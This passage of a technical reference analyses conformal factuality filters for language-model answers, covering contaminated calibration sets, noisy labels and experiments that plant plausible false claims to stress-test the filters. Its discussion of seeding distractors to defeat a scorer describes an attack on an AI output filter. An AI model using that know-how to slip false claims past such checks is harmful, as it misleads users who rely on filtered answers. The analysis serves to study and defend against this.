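A developer with clean calibration data might expect up to a share ε of contaminated responses in deployment and want the overall failure rate to stay at or below α, whatever the contaminated responses look like. The developer then has to calibrate at a smaller allowed error, α′, chosen so that (1 − ε)α′ + ε = α. Solving for α′ gives

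α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε).

With α = 10% and ε = 5%, α′ is 5.3%, so the developer has to calibrate as if the target were 94.7%.

The same expression appeared above as the lowest failure rate that contaminated calibration data can produce. Suppose the developer keeps the 90% target but adds responses with extremely convincing false claims until they make up 5% of the calibration set. These responses use up half of the allowed error, which leaves only the other half for the clean responses. The resulting cutoff is the same as the one a clean calibration set would give at a 94.7% target. In the worst case, then, seeding the calibration data with false claims has the same effect on the cutoff as tightening the target.

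| Contaminated share of responses | Calibration level for a 90% target | For a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| 4% | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 94.7% | none |
| 8% | 97.8% | none |
| 10% | none | none |

When ε reaches α, α′ falls to zero. The contaminated responses alone could then account for all the allowed error, and only a filter that deletes everything is safe. A 95% guarantee against arbitrary contamination therefore requires knowing that less than 5% of responses are contaminated.

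Small calibration sets make the adjustment more damaging. With 30 calibration responses, a 94.7% target already selects the highest V, the same cutoff that emptied so many of Rehman and Yeh's responses at 95%. Protecting a 95% target against 2% contamination requires at least 32 calibration responses, and with only 30 the cutoff is infinite.

### How the published bounds compare

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves that the error rate with contaminated calibration data is at most α/(1 − ε) if the data points are independent and the deployment data are clean. The bound holds for calibration sets of any size. Calibrating at α(1 − ε), which is 9.5% in the running example, is therefore enough to keep the clean error rate at or below α.

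This correction is easy to confuse with α′, which is stricter (5.3% in the same example). This correction protects against a calibration set that makes deployment look easier than it is, while α′ protects against false claims that appear in deployment but not in calibration. A developer who applied this correction to contaminated deployment data would still face a worst-case failure rate of about 14% (0.95 × 9.5% + 5%).

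The multiplicative bound doesn't carry over to contaminated deployment because it requires the calibration data to contain everything that deployment contains, only diluted. It becomes useless if deployment includes a kind of response that never occurs in calibration. Barber and colleagues also have a more general bound that covers this case, based on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For independent data, coverage falls by at most about twice the distance between calibration and deployment. With 5% contamination the distance is at most 5%, so the general bound allows a failure rate of almost 20% at a 90% target. The mixture calculation above gives 14.5% because it uses more information about how the two distributions differ.

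*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error rate on clean deployment data from both sides. With a large calibration set, this rate differs from α by at most ε times the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of clean and contaminated scores. That gap is at most 1, so the error rate in the running example lies between 5% and 15%. Comparing the formulas shows that this upper limit is tighter than Barber and colleagues' when the two sources are nearly alike, and looser once the gap exceeds α/(1 − ε), or about 0.105 here.

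Clarkson and colleagues also show when contamination is harmless to the guarantee. In the usual conformal setting, a higher score means a worse fit, and V plays the same role in a filter. If contaminated scores stochastically dominate clean ones, meaning that a contaminated score is at least as likely as a clean one to exceed any given threshold, then clean data keep their guarantee at any level of contamination. In a regression experiment with a 90% target, they contaminated 20% of the data with noise of varying size. Coverage of clean points was above the target when the contaminating noise was larger than the ordinary noise, and below it when smaller.

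For a filter, this means that convincing false claims in the calibration set don't endanger the guarantee for clean responses. Dominance is stronger than necessary, since by the formula above the guarantee holds whenever g is at least α at the cutoff actually used.

Until recently, most work on contamination was about the guarantee, which doesn't cover how useful the output is. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) studies usefulness in regression, where conformal prediction outputs an interval around a predicted number and a longer interval is less informative. In the simplest version, the interval's length is twice the calibrated threshold, so the paper's results about length apply directly to a filter's cutoff.

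They derive exactly how far contamination can move the threshold. With α = 10% and ε = 5%, contamination can raise it from the 90th percentile of the clean scores to at most the 94.7th, or lower it to no less than the 89.5th. As ε approaches α, the upward shift grows without limit while the downward shift stays bounded, so the breakdown point is exactly ε = α. If the scores have a maximum, such as 1, as they often do in a filter, the cutoff moves to the top of the scale and the filter deletes nearly everything.

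Going up 4.7 percentiles raises the cutoff only slightly if many clean calibration responses have a V near it, but can raise it a lot if few do. Scores are usually sparse at high percentiles, so the cutoff rises faster and faster as contamination increases. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with 5,000 calibration points and a 90% target, the error in interval length rose sharply as contamination approached 10%.

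Zhang and colleagues also tested four milder, realistic kinds of contamination, such as shifted averages and heavy-tailed noise, on Abalone, a standard regression dataset. The interval lengths mostly stayed closer to their clean values than under the worst case, although they still deteriorated sharply in several settings near 10%. The worst-case level α′ is therefore safe for someone who knows only ε, but it can be much stricter than necessary.

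### One bad response in a small calibration set

The formulas so far describe large calibration sets, in which the contaminated share is close to ε. In a small set, that share varies a lot. If each of 30 calibration responses has a 5% chance of being contaminated, the chance that at least one is contaminated is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%.

The target determines how many contaminated responses it takes to control the cutoff. With 30 responses, one is enough at a 95% target, but three are needed at 90%. The table assumes that contaminated responses always have a higher V than clean ones.

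| Target | Cutoff with 30 responses | Contaminated responses needed to set it | Chance of at least that many at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | sixth-highest V | 6 | 0.3% |
| 85% | fourth-highest V | 4 | 6.1% |
| 90% | third-highest V | 3 | 18.8% |
| 92.5% | second-highest V | 2 | 44.6% |
| 95% | highest V | 1 | 78.5% |

Contaminated responses raise the cutoff even when none of them sets it. With a 90% target and two contaminated responses, the cutoff is the third-highest V, which is the highest clean one, so the filter behaves as it would at a much stricter target.

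A larger calibration set solves this problem only if ε is below α. With 1,000 responses and a 90% target, contaminated responses set the cutoff only if they fill the top 100 places. At a contamination rate of 5%, the expected number of contaminated responses is 50, and reaching 100 is practically impossible. At a 95% target, they need to fill only the top 50 places, so the chance that they set the cutoff is still about one in two.

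A developer who deliberately contaminates the calibration set can remove this randomness by replacing a fixed number of responses instead of replacing each with a fixed probability. Zhang and colleagues show that their analysis also covers fixed replacement, without the extra term for random counts. With 30 responses, however, the developer can only choose contamination rates in steps of about 3.3 percentage points.

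### When the labels are wrong

Mislabeling a true claim as false adds it to the claims over which V takes the maximum, so the error can raise V but never lower it. Mislabeling a false claim as true removes it from that set, which can only lower V or leave it unchanged.

Label errors have more chances to raise V than to lower it. Suppose a response has 16 true and 4 false claims, and the labeller gets 2% of each kind wrong at random. The labeller then has a 28% chance of marking at least one true claim false, but only a 2% chance of missing the highest-scoring false claim. Random label errors therefore tend to raise the cutoff, especially in longer responses.

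The loss can be large even if the scorer is perfect. Suppose each response has 20 claims, all true, and a labeller marks 2% of true claims false. A third of the responses (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%) then appear to contain a false claim. Suppose also that label errors are unrelated to scores and scores are independent of each other. If the filter keeps a share p of true claims, the probability that a response has a wrongly marked claim above the cutoff is 1 − (1 − 0.02p)²⁰. In a large calibration set, this probability equals α, which determines p.

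| Target | True claims kept (power) | Non-empty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 100% |
| 90% | 26% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 13% | 94% |
| 99% | 2.5% | 40% |

The unfiltered responses contain no false claims, yet at a 90% target the filter deletes three quarters of their content. Adding false claims that all score below the true ones would not change these figures. With five claims per response instead of 20, 9.6% of the responses would appear to contain a false claim. That is within the 10% error that a 90% target allows, so the filter would delete nothing.

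Labelling errors probably fall in less harmful places than this calculation assumes, because labellers are more likely to get ambiguous claims wrong, and a good scorer gives those claims lower scores than clear-cut ones. But the error rate may be higher than 2%. Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from FActScore biographies and compared their labels with those of GPT-5 nano, the model that labels claims in their experiments. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on only 73.0%.

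Chen and colleagues fairly conclude that the model performs on par with individual human annotators, but the figures also show how uncertain the labels are. When two people give opposite labels to 27% of claims, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 13.5%. The comparison doesn't show how often the model is wrong. But the model's instructions are to mark a claim false if it is ambiguous or if the reference text doesn't support it well. Any resulting errors would mostly be true claims marked false, which preserve the guarantee but make the filter remove more content.

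Errors in the other direction are rarer but can do more harm to the guarantee than the mixture model suggests. Suppose that the labeller overlooks false claims in 5% of responses, and that these are the responses whose false claims score highest. At a 90% target, 10% of responses appear to have a false claim above the cutoff and another 5% have one that the labeller missed, so the real failure rate is 15%. The mixture model's limit of 10.5% doesn't apply, because it assumes that the other 95% of the calibration set is a fair sample of clean responses, and here that 95% lacks the worst cases. This could realistically happen when the labeller and the scorer are both language models, since the labeller could mark as true the same false claims that the scorer rates highly.

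### Evidence from image classification

Most research on label errors in conformal prediction concerns classification, where a larger set of candidate labels is less informative, much like a filtered response with fewer claims. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of label errors on 10,000 images, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one person's label for each image, which differed from the majority vote about 5% of the time. With a 90% target, the sets grew and contained the majority label about 93% of the time.

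Einbinder and colleagues explain that label noise usually spreads the scores out, which raises the threshold. They conclude that users can generally feel safe with noisy labels. In a simulation, however, coverage fell below the target when they relabelled examples from the rarest classes as the most common one. This kind of mislabelling occurs in medicine, where an annotator may mistake a rare abnormal case for a normal one. They also prove that any label noise reduces coverage for at least one scoring function.

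Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, show that label noise changes coverage by exactly the difference between the clean and noisy score distributions at the calibrated threshold, which can be positive or negative. They prove that noise makes the sets conservative if errors depend only on the true label and the classifier tends to give the true label a better score than any other label. But they note that it is unclear how to check the condition on the classifier in practice.

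*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that update their threshold after each new label, when a known share of labels is replaced by random ones. Noise makes the prediction sets too cautious if they contain, on average, less than a share 1 − α of all classes, and too lenient if they contain more. This follows from the mixture formula, where g is the probability that a random label falls outside the set. Here g is one minus the set's share of all classes, and the switch from cautious to lenient happens where g equals α. With a 90% target and ten classes, noise would make the sets too lenient only if they contained more than nine classes on average.

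### Corrections for noisy labels

Knowing how labels go wrong makes it possible to remove some of the excess caution. Clarkson and colleagues' method, Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction, needs a table with the probability of each true label given each observed label. Inverting this table turns the score distributions of the noisy data into an estimate of the clean distribution. The method then computes how much extra coverage the noise creates at each threshold and picks the lowest threshold that still reaches the target with this extra coverage included. It also adds a margin for errors in the estimate.

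They tested it on CIFAR-10N, a set of images in ten classes with labels from crowd workers, at a 90% target.

| Share of wrong labels | Standard method: coverage | Average set size | Corrected method: coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 1.51 | 90.9% | 1.51 |
| 9.03% | 94.0% | 2.00 | 89.9% | 1.55 |
| 17.23% | 97.3% | 3.00 | 90.2% | 1.67 |
| 40.21% | 99.0% | 5.47 | 91.7% | 2.19 |

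In the worst case, a 90% target breaks down at 10% contamination. Here, 40% of the labels were wrong, but the standard method still excluded almost half of the classes because ordinary labelling mistakes are far from the worst case. However, it returned more than three times as many classes as it did with clean labels, and the correction removed most of that increase.

The method assumes that the noise level is known. Clarkson and colleagues call this "not very realistic", but add that an upper limit may be available in some applications. For CIFAR-10N, they could estimate the noise because they already had a set of labels that they treated as correct. Sesia and colleagues have a similar method with a finite-sample guarantee, and a version that needs only a confidence region for the noise probabilities. Xi and colleagues correct the rule that updates the threshold. On ImageNet, a large image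 dataset, with 15% random labels and a 90% coverage target, their correction reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage from 8.4 percentage points to 0.2, and the average prediction set from 171 classes to 13.

All three corrections assume that the chance of a labelling error depends only on the true label. This doesn't hold for claims, because labellers are told to mark ambiguous claims false and so are more likely to misjudge a borderline truth than an obvious one. The corrections also assume that each data point has one label, whereas V combines the labels of every claim in a response. Einbinder and colleagues describe a correction that needs neither assumption, based on the total variation distance between clean and noisy data, but they doubt that it is useful because that distance is hard to estimate. In the example of the overlooked falsehoods, this correction would require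 calibrating at a target of about 95% to guarantee 90%.

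## How the loss grows with the target and the share of false claims

Huber's model counts contaminated responses, but people usually measure errors per claim. Chen and colleagues, for example, set their distractor rate as a share of claims. A low rate of false claims can still mean a high rate of contaminated responses, because one false claim is enough to make a response fail.

### From false claims to faulty responses

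If each of a response's m claims is false with probability ρ, independently of the others, all m are true with probability (1 − ρ)ᵐ. Therefore

share of responses with at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵐ.

With 10% of claims false and 20 claims per response, this comes to 88%.

| Share of claims that are false | 5 claims per response | 10 claims | 20 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
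| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A filter with a 90% target can keep every claim only if at most 10% of responses contain a false one. For 20-claim responses, this limit is reached when about 0.5% of claims are false. A distractor rate of 0.5% of claims would also use up nearly all of the allowed error in the worst-case bound for contaminated responses.

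When language models write long answers from memory, their share of false claims is far above 0.5%. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies and texts about science and geography, with about 25 claims per response. Between 65% and 79% of the claims were correct, depending on the model and the topic. They also graded whole sentences, which showed the same effect on a smaller scale. In GPT-4o's biographies, 79.2% of claims were correct but only 53.2% of sentences were.

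Two models with the same share of unsupported claims can differ in how many of their responses contain one. In Rehman and Yeh's agentic runs on HotpotQA, about 12% of each model's claims were unsupported before filtering, but 18.6% of Luna's responses and 29.1% of Llama's contained at least one such claim. Either Llama wrote longer answers or Luna's unsupported claims were more often in the same response, but the paper doesn't give claim counts. On TriviaQA, Luna's answers probably often had only one claim, since those that weren't empty after filtering at the 85% target kept 97.5% of their claims on average. This would explain why the two rates were close, at 12.4% of claims and 14.7% of responses.

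The share of responses counted as faulty also depends on which errors count. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports error rates by claim and by response for four older models. For o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of responses had at least one major incorrect claim. At o3's average of roughly nine claims per response, the formula predicts that 70% of responses would contain any incorrect claim. The 22.0% figure counts only major errors, so comparing it with the prediction doesn't test the formula. But the gap suggests that a developer who labels only major errors as false could calibrate against far fewer faulty responses.

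### A model with independent claims

The conversion gives the share of responses that need filtering, but not how much the filter deletes. The model below, which is original to this reference, estimates that loss.

Suppose every response has m claims, each false with probability ρ. The scores of false claims follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of true claims follow the same distribution shifted up by d, the separation. All claims and scores are independent, and the calibration set is large enough for the filter to meet its target exactly.

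Let p be the chance that a false claim's score exceeds the cutoff λ, and t the chance that a true claim's score does. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

p = 1 − Φ(λ) and t = 1 − Φ(λ − d).

A given claim is both false and above the cutoff with probability ρp. A filtered response is clean if this happens to none of its m claims, so calibration chooses the cutoff at which

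(1 − ρp)ᵐ = 1 − α, which gives p = (1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)) / ρ.

If this value of p is 1 or more, the filter deletes nothing. Otherwise p determines λ, and λ determines t, which is the filter's power. A claim of either kind survives with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)t, so

non-empty rate = 1 − (1 − ρp − (1 − ρ)t)ᵐ.

If each response has ten claims, 30% of them false, with d = 0.5 and a 90% target, the filter can keep a false claim with probability p = (1 − 0.9^(1/10))/0.3 = 0.0105/0.3 = 3.5%. This sets the cutoff at 1.81, which only 9.5% of true claims exceed. Averaged over true and false claims, the probability that a claim survives is 7.7%, so the filter removes all ten with probability 0.923¹⁰, or 45%.

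The table repeats this calculation for other values, keeping ten claims per response. Each cell gives the non-empty rate, then power, in percent.

| Target | Share of claims that are false | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 / 21 | 99 / 38 | 100 / 76 |
| 90% | 10% | 67 / 10 | 91 / 23 | 100 / 60 |
| 90% | 20% | 42 / 5 | 71 / 13 | 99 / 45 |
| 90% | 30% | 30 / 3 | 55 / 9 | 96 / 38 |
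| 95% | 5% | 66 / 10 | 91 / 22 | 100 / 59 |
| 95% | 10% | 41 / 5 | 72 / 13 | 99 / 45 |
| 95% | 20% | 23 / 3 | 48 / 7 | 95 / 33 |
| 95% | 30% | 16 / 2 | 35 / 5 | 88 / 27 |

With d = 0.5, raising the share of false claims from 5% to 30% lowers the non-empty rate from 99% to 55% at the 90% target, and from 91% to 35% at the 95% target. With d = 1.5, the same increase empties hardly any responses at the 90% target, but it still halves power, from 76% to 38%.

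Raising the target from 90% to 95% removes about as many true claims as doubling the share of false claims. With d = 0.5, power is 13% both at a 90% target with 20% of claims false and at a 95% target with 10% false. The effects are similar because p is approximately α/(mρ) when α is small. Halving the allowed error, doubling the share of false claims or doubling the length of responses therefore roughly halves p and raises the cutoff by about the same amount.

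The drop in power when p halves depends on the separation, d. With no separation, power also halves. At the 90% target, raising the share of false claims from 10% to 20% removes 42% of the surviving true claims when d = 0.5 and 24% when d = 1.5.

### The limit for a scorer that knows nothing

When d = 0, true and false claims are equally likely to survive, so t = p and the non-empty rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. As responses get longer, mp approaches −ln(1 − α)/ρ, and (1 − p)ᵐ approaches e^(−mp). Putting these together gives

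non-empty rate ≈ 1 − (1 − α)^(1/ρ).

For α = 10% and ρ = 25%, the approximate non-empty rate is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The exact rate for ten claims is 35%, so the approximation is already good at that length. For small α, the non-empty rate is roughly α/ρ, which explains the proportional fall in the earlier example with random scores.

The same argument works for any scorer if f, the share of surviving claims that are false, replaces ρ:

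non-empty rate ≈ 1 − (1 − α)^(1/f).

If one in 20 surviving claims is false, about 88% of responses are non-empty at a 90% target. If the share of false claims stays at one in 20 when the target rises to 95%, the non-empty rate falls to 64%. To keep the rate at 88%, the scorer would have to separate true claims from false ones well enough at the top of its score range that only about one in 40 surviving claims is false.

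### How far apart real scores lie

Researchers usually report a scorer's quality as its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A scorer that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. In the model, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), so readers can convert a published AUROC into a separation d.

Bouchard and colleagues compared scorers on ten combinations of model and dataset. The best scorer for each combination had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, equivalent to a separation between 0.62 and 1.19. One of the strongest methods sampled ten more responses to the same prompt and measured how strongly they entailed each claim. Methods that turned each claim into a question and checked whether the model answered it consistently were much weaker, with separations between about 0.2 and 0.56. The d = 1.5 column therefore represents a better scorer than any in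 their study, while the d = 0.5 column represents one a little worse than the best scorer on the hardest combination.

One of their results can be used to check the model. When they removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. With their best AUROC for those biographies, the model predicts 89.6%. The close match is encouraging, but it tests only the middle of the score range, and strict targets depend on the highest-scoring 1% or 2% of false claims.

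For the same biographies, at 25 claims per response, the model predicts a non-empty rate of 96% at a 90% target and 87% at a 95% target, with power of only 16% and 11%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's texts on science and geography, where the separation is 0.62 and 31.5% of claims are false, the predicted non-empty rates at the same targets are 66% and 45%, with power of 5.5% and 3%.

### Longer responses hide the loss

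The non-empty rate can be high even when the filter removes almost all claims, especially in long responses. The next table varies only the number of claims, keeping the target at 90%, d at 0.5 and the share of false claims at 30%.

| Claims per response | Non-empty rate | Power | True claims kept per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 52.8% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 49.5% | 24.2% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 0.66 |
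| 30 | 60.5% | 3.9% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 66.5% | 1.4% | 0.98 |

The non-empty rate is higher for longer responses, but the filter still removes most of their true claims. On average, a 30-claim response has 21 true claims, and the filter keeps fewer than one. Making responses 100 times longer less than triples the number of true claims the filter keeps.

This happens because a 90% target allows only about 0.1 surviving false claims per response, whatever its length. A longer response contains more false claims, so the cutoff has to rise to stay within that limit, and the higher cutoff also removes nearly all of the additional true claims. Asking a language model for a more detailed answer therefore adds little to what a reader sees after filtering.

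### A published relative of the model

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, which introduces a filtering method called MACI, uses a similar independence assumption to derive the best possible filter. This ideal filter assumes a scorer that gives the exact probability that each claim is true. If the claims' labels are independent given the prompt and the claims, the probability that a set of claims is entirely true is the product of their individual probabilities. The filter adds claims from most to least probable, stopping before the product falls below the target. To hit the target exactly, it then decides at random whether to add the next claim.

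Even this filter removes a lot of true content. If every claim has a 99% chance of being true, the filter can keep only ten claims at a 90% target, since 0.99¹⁰ is 90.4% and an eleventh claim would bring the product below 90%. A 30-claim response would lose two thirds of its claims, almost all of them true. At a 95% target, the filter could keep only five claims, apart from the occasional random extra one.

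The benchmark and the model above both use up a fixed allowance of expected false claims. The benchmark does this separately within each response, whereas the model applies one cutoff to all responses, as ordinary conformal filtering does.

### Where the model fails

Independence is the least realistic assumption. False claims tend to cluster, since a language model that confuses two people will probably get several facts wrong at once. In the extreme case, every response is either entirely true or entirely false. With ten claims, d = 0.5 and a 90% target, the filter would then delete nothing if 10% of claims were false, because only 10% of responses would contain false claims. If errors were independent, power would be 23%. With 30% of claims false, clustering raises power only from 9% to 10% and the non-empty rate from 55% to 57%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the losses mainly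 when false claims are rare.

Some evidence suggests that errors often cluster. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* tests a non-conformal filter on biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which averaged 27 claims. The filter kept 97% of the claims, and 12% of the filtered biographies contained no false claim. If errors were independent, fewer than 8% of the surviving claims would have to be false to produce that result. Bouchard and colleagues' models, most of them much newer, got 21% to 35% of their biography claims wrong.

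The MACI researchers tested the independence assumption by giving the verifying models all of a response's claims at once instead of one at a time. Retention hardly changed, so they concluded that the assumption does little harm. However, this only tests whether seeing the other claims changes the scores, and errors can cluster even if the scores stay the same.

Scores can also be correlated within a response, for example if a scorer gives high scores to every claim about a famous person. This raises power but lowers the non-empty rate. Suppose all claims in a response share the same random variation in their scores, while the overall spread stays the same. With ten claims, 30% of them false, d = 0.5 and a 90% target, power rises from 9% to 22% and the non-empty rate falls from 55% to 22%. Power rises because high-scoring false claims are concentrated in fewer responses, which lowers the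 cutoff. The surviving true claims are also concentrated in fewer responses, so more responses end up empty.

Ties usually make the loss larger than the model predicts. A scorer that answers only yes or no gives every claim a score of 1 or 0. If more than 10% of responses contain a false claim with a score of 1, a 90% target puts the cutoff at 1, and a filter that keeps only claims above the cutoff deletes everything. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got better results when they asked for numeric scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

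A filter that also keeps claims exactly at the cutoff retains more, but can miss its target. This probably happened when the MACI researchers ran Mohri and Hashimoto's method on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists. They set targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, and at each target the method kept 13% of claims and 91% of filtered responses had no false claims. The cutoff had probably reached the top of a coarse scale, with about 9% of responses containing a false claim that had the maximum score.

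Adversarial false claims also increase the loss, because their scores don't fit the model's distribution for false claims. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept a distractor only if the language model that wrote it rated it as something it might have produced itself. Suppose 10% of claims are false and half of these are so convincing that they score like true claims. With ten claims per response, d = 1.5 and a 90% target, power drops from 60% to 20%, and the non-empty rate drops from nearly 100% to 88%. These figures apply if the calibration set contains the same convincing claims. If they appear only in deployment, the filter keeps more true claims but misses its target.

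## Experiments with distractors in calibration and test data

Chen and colleagues tested conformal filters in March 2026 by planting distractors in the data. When only the test responses contained distractors, the filters missed their targets. When the calibration set also contained enough distractors, the filters met their targets but left many more responses empty. The paper plots these results but gives no table of non-empty rates, so it establishes the direction of each effect much better than the size.

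### Planting plausible false claims

The experiments used three datasets. Every question came with a reference text, which both the generator and the scorers could read.

| Dataset | Questions | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Requests for biographies of 601 people | The person's Wikipedia page |
| MATH | 1,050 competition problems | Background knowledge for the problem, written by GPT-5 nano |
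| Natural Questions | 1,000 search queries | The long answer that comes with the dataset |

GPT-5 nano was given the question, the reference text and a claim, and wrote a distractor, which is a false but plausible version of the claim, for example with a slightly changed date. A second prompt checked whether a language model might plausibly make this false claim by mistake. If not, GPT-5 nano tried again. In one example from the prompts, the correct answer is "Canberra" and the distractor is "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

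This procedure selects claims that sound like a language model's mistakes, whether or not they receive high scores. The scorer also always had access to a text that contradicted the distractor or at least failed to support it. Someone trying to defeat a particular scorer could probably choose more damaging distractors.

Chen and colleagues then replaced a fixed proportion of the true claims in each response with distractors. At a 10% rate, a response with ten true claims gets one distractor, so nearly every response of that length contains a false claim. The worst-case correction for contaminated responses can't help here, because at a 90% target it stops working once 10% of responses are contaminated.

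### Distractors in the test responses only

In the first experiment, the calibration set was clean and distractors replaced 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses. With Qwen3-4B as the scorer on FActScore, response-level factuality dropped sharply as the replacement rate rose and fell below the target. The same happened with Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B. On MATH, factuality fell rapidly even at the 10% rate.

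Raising the target brought factuality back up only when the target was very high, and power then fell substantially. Chen and colleagues show this loss for FActScore at the 10% rate and describe a similarly large loss on Natural Questions.

The direction of these results was certain in advance, because replacing true claims with false ones can't lower a response's V. The experiment was useful for measuring how large the effect is with real scorers.

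### Distractors in the calibration set as well

A developer who expects distractors in deployment can add some to the calibration set. In the second experiment, the distractor rate stayed at 25% in the test data and was 10%, 25% or 50% in the calibration data. With a calibration rate of 10%, factuality remained far below the target. At 25% it reached the target, and at 50% the filter became stricter than necessary.

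The success at 25% is unsurprising, because both sets then contained the same kind of distractors at the same rate. In practice, a developer would have to know both the rate and the kind of false claims to expect.

They compared the non-empty rate with no distractors in either set to the rate with 25% distractors in both. The rate dropped significantly on FActScore, and on Natural Questions the filter frequently returned nothing. The drop was steepest on MATH, where they say the rate fell "precipitously". They report the same trade-off on all three datasets with each of the three scoring models.

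The table below estimates how large these effects could be, using calculations from the earlier model with independent claims rather than readings from the published curves. It assumes ten claims per response, 10% of them false before any distractors, a separation of 1, a 90% target and a large calibration set. Each cell gives response-level factuality, then the non-empty rate, in percent.

| Distractors in calibration | Distractors in test | Distractors score like ordinary false claims | Distractors score like true claims |
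|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90.0 / 99.0 | 90.0 / 99.0 |
| None | 25% | 70.7 / 97.3 | 34.7 / 99.0 |
| 10% | 25% | 83.5 / 89.8 | 78.1 / 62.8 |
| 25% | 25% | 90.0 / 78.9 | 90.0 / 34.1 |
| 50% | 25% | 94.0 / 65.8 | 94.8 / 19.0 |
| 25% | None | 96.8 / 86.5 | 99.6 / 34.1 |

The model reproduces the pattern in both experiments, and its results depend heavily on the distractors' scores. With 25% distractors in both sets, the filter answers 79% of questions if the distractors score like ordinary false claims, but only 34% if they score like true ones. In the second case, 29% of the non-empty answers contain a false claim (0.10/0.341), even though the filter meets its 90% target.

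The last row shows how much distractors in the calibration set tighten the effective target. With 25% distractors in calibration, a nominal 90% target gives the same cutoff as a 96.8% or 99.6% target would with a clean calibration set, depending on the distractors' scores. Power falls from 40% to 20% when the effective target is 96.8%, and to 4.5% when it is 99.6%.

Adding distractors to the calibration data and raising the factuality target both work only by changing the cutoff, so the two experiments test the same remedy. For the same factuality, adding distractors can't save any true claims that a higher target would delete. It does provide an estimate of how high the target needs to be, but that estimate is only as good as the guess about future distractors.

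### Why the non-empty rate fell

The published comparison of non-empty rates adds distractors to both the calibration set and the test set. Distractors in the calibration set raise the cutoff, while those in the test set leave fewer true claims that could pass it. Some of the extra empty responses could therefore have appeared even if the cutoff had stayed the same.

In the model, this second cause, altering the test responses, has a fairly small effect. If distractors score like ordinary false claims, the non-empty rate falls by about 20 percentage points in total, of which altering the test responses accounts for less than 2 at the clean cutoff and about 8 at the stricter one. If distractors score like true claims, it accounts for none of the fall, because a distractor is then as likely to survive as the claim it replaced.

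The experiment lacks a control that applies both cutoffs, the clean one and the one calibrated with distractors, to the same test responses. Chen and colleagues already had most of what they needed, since their first experiment applied a clean cutoff to responses with 25% distractors. Comparing the non-empty rate from that run with the rate when both sets contain distractors would isolate the effect of the cutoff. Comparing power would also work if the replaced claims were chosen at random, because removing true claims at random doesn't change the share of the remaining true claims that pass a given cutoff.

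The opposite combination, with distractors in calibration and a clean test set, would be more useful to a developer because it measures what is lost by preparing for false claims that do not appear. In the model, this precaution reduces the non-empty rate from 99% to 86.5% in the milder case and to 34% in the worse one.

### Can the scorers recognise distractors?

Chen and colleagues attribute the empty responses to stricter cutoffs and conclude that the scorers cannot distinguish distractors from true claims. The attribution is almost certainly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because adding false claims of any kind will raise the cutoff unless the scorer is nearly perfect. In the milder column of the table, the scorer detects distractors as well as other false claims, and the filter still empties a fifth of responses.

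The direct test would compare the scores of distractors with the scores of the true claims they replaced. An AUROC near 0.5 would support the conclusion. One close to the scorer's AUROC on ordinary false claims would mean that the distractors did harm mostly because of how many there were.

The explanation is most convincing for MATH. A Wikipedia page usually states a person's birth year, so a scorer can check a biography against the page. The MATH reference texts contain definitions, theorems and formulas, but GPT-5 nano was instructed not to solve the problem, so no sentence in them confirms that an intermediate result is 40 and not 42. The scorer has to do the calculation itself, and small entailment models are poorly suited to that. Chen and colleagues likewise point to subtle numerical changes as the reason mathematical claims are so vulnerable.

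The group's 2025 workshop paper, *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, had already tested scorers with deliberately false claims. It compared entailment scores with a language model's confidence scores, given with or without the reference text. Confidence scores that used the reference generally had the highest power and were more robust, while entailment scores let through the smallest share of false claims. Both can be true because a scorer that lets through few claims of any kind also lets through few false ones. The workshop paper measured factuality, power and the share of false claims that survived. The 2026 paper added the non-empty rate, which shows how often filtering leaves a response empty.

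### Reference texts that are always right

All these experiments assume perfect retrieval, meaning that the reference text contains the answer or enough information to derive it. Chen and colleagues assumed this to separate the filter's behaviour from search quality. The assumption also excludes one of the most likely sources of false claims in a real system, a search that returns the wrong document.

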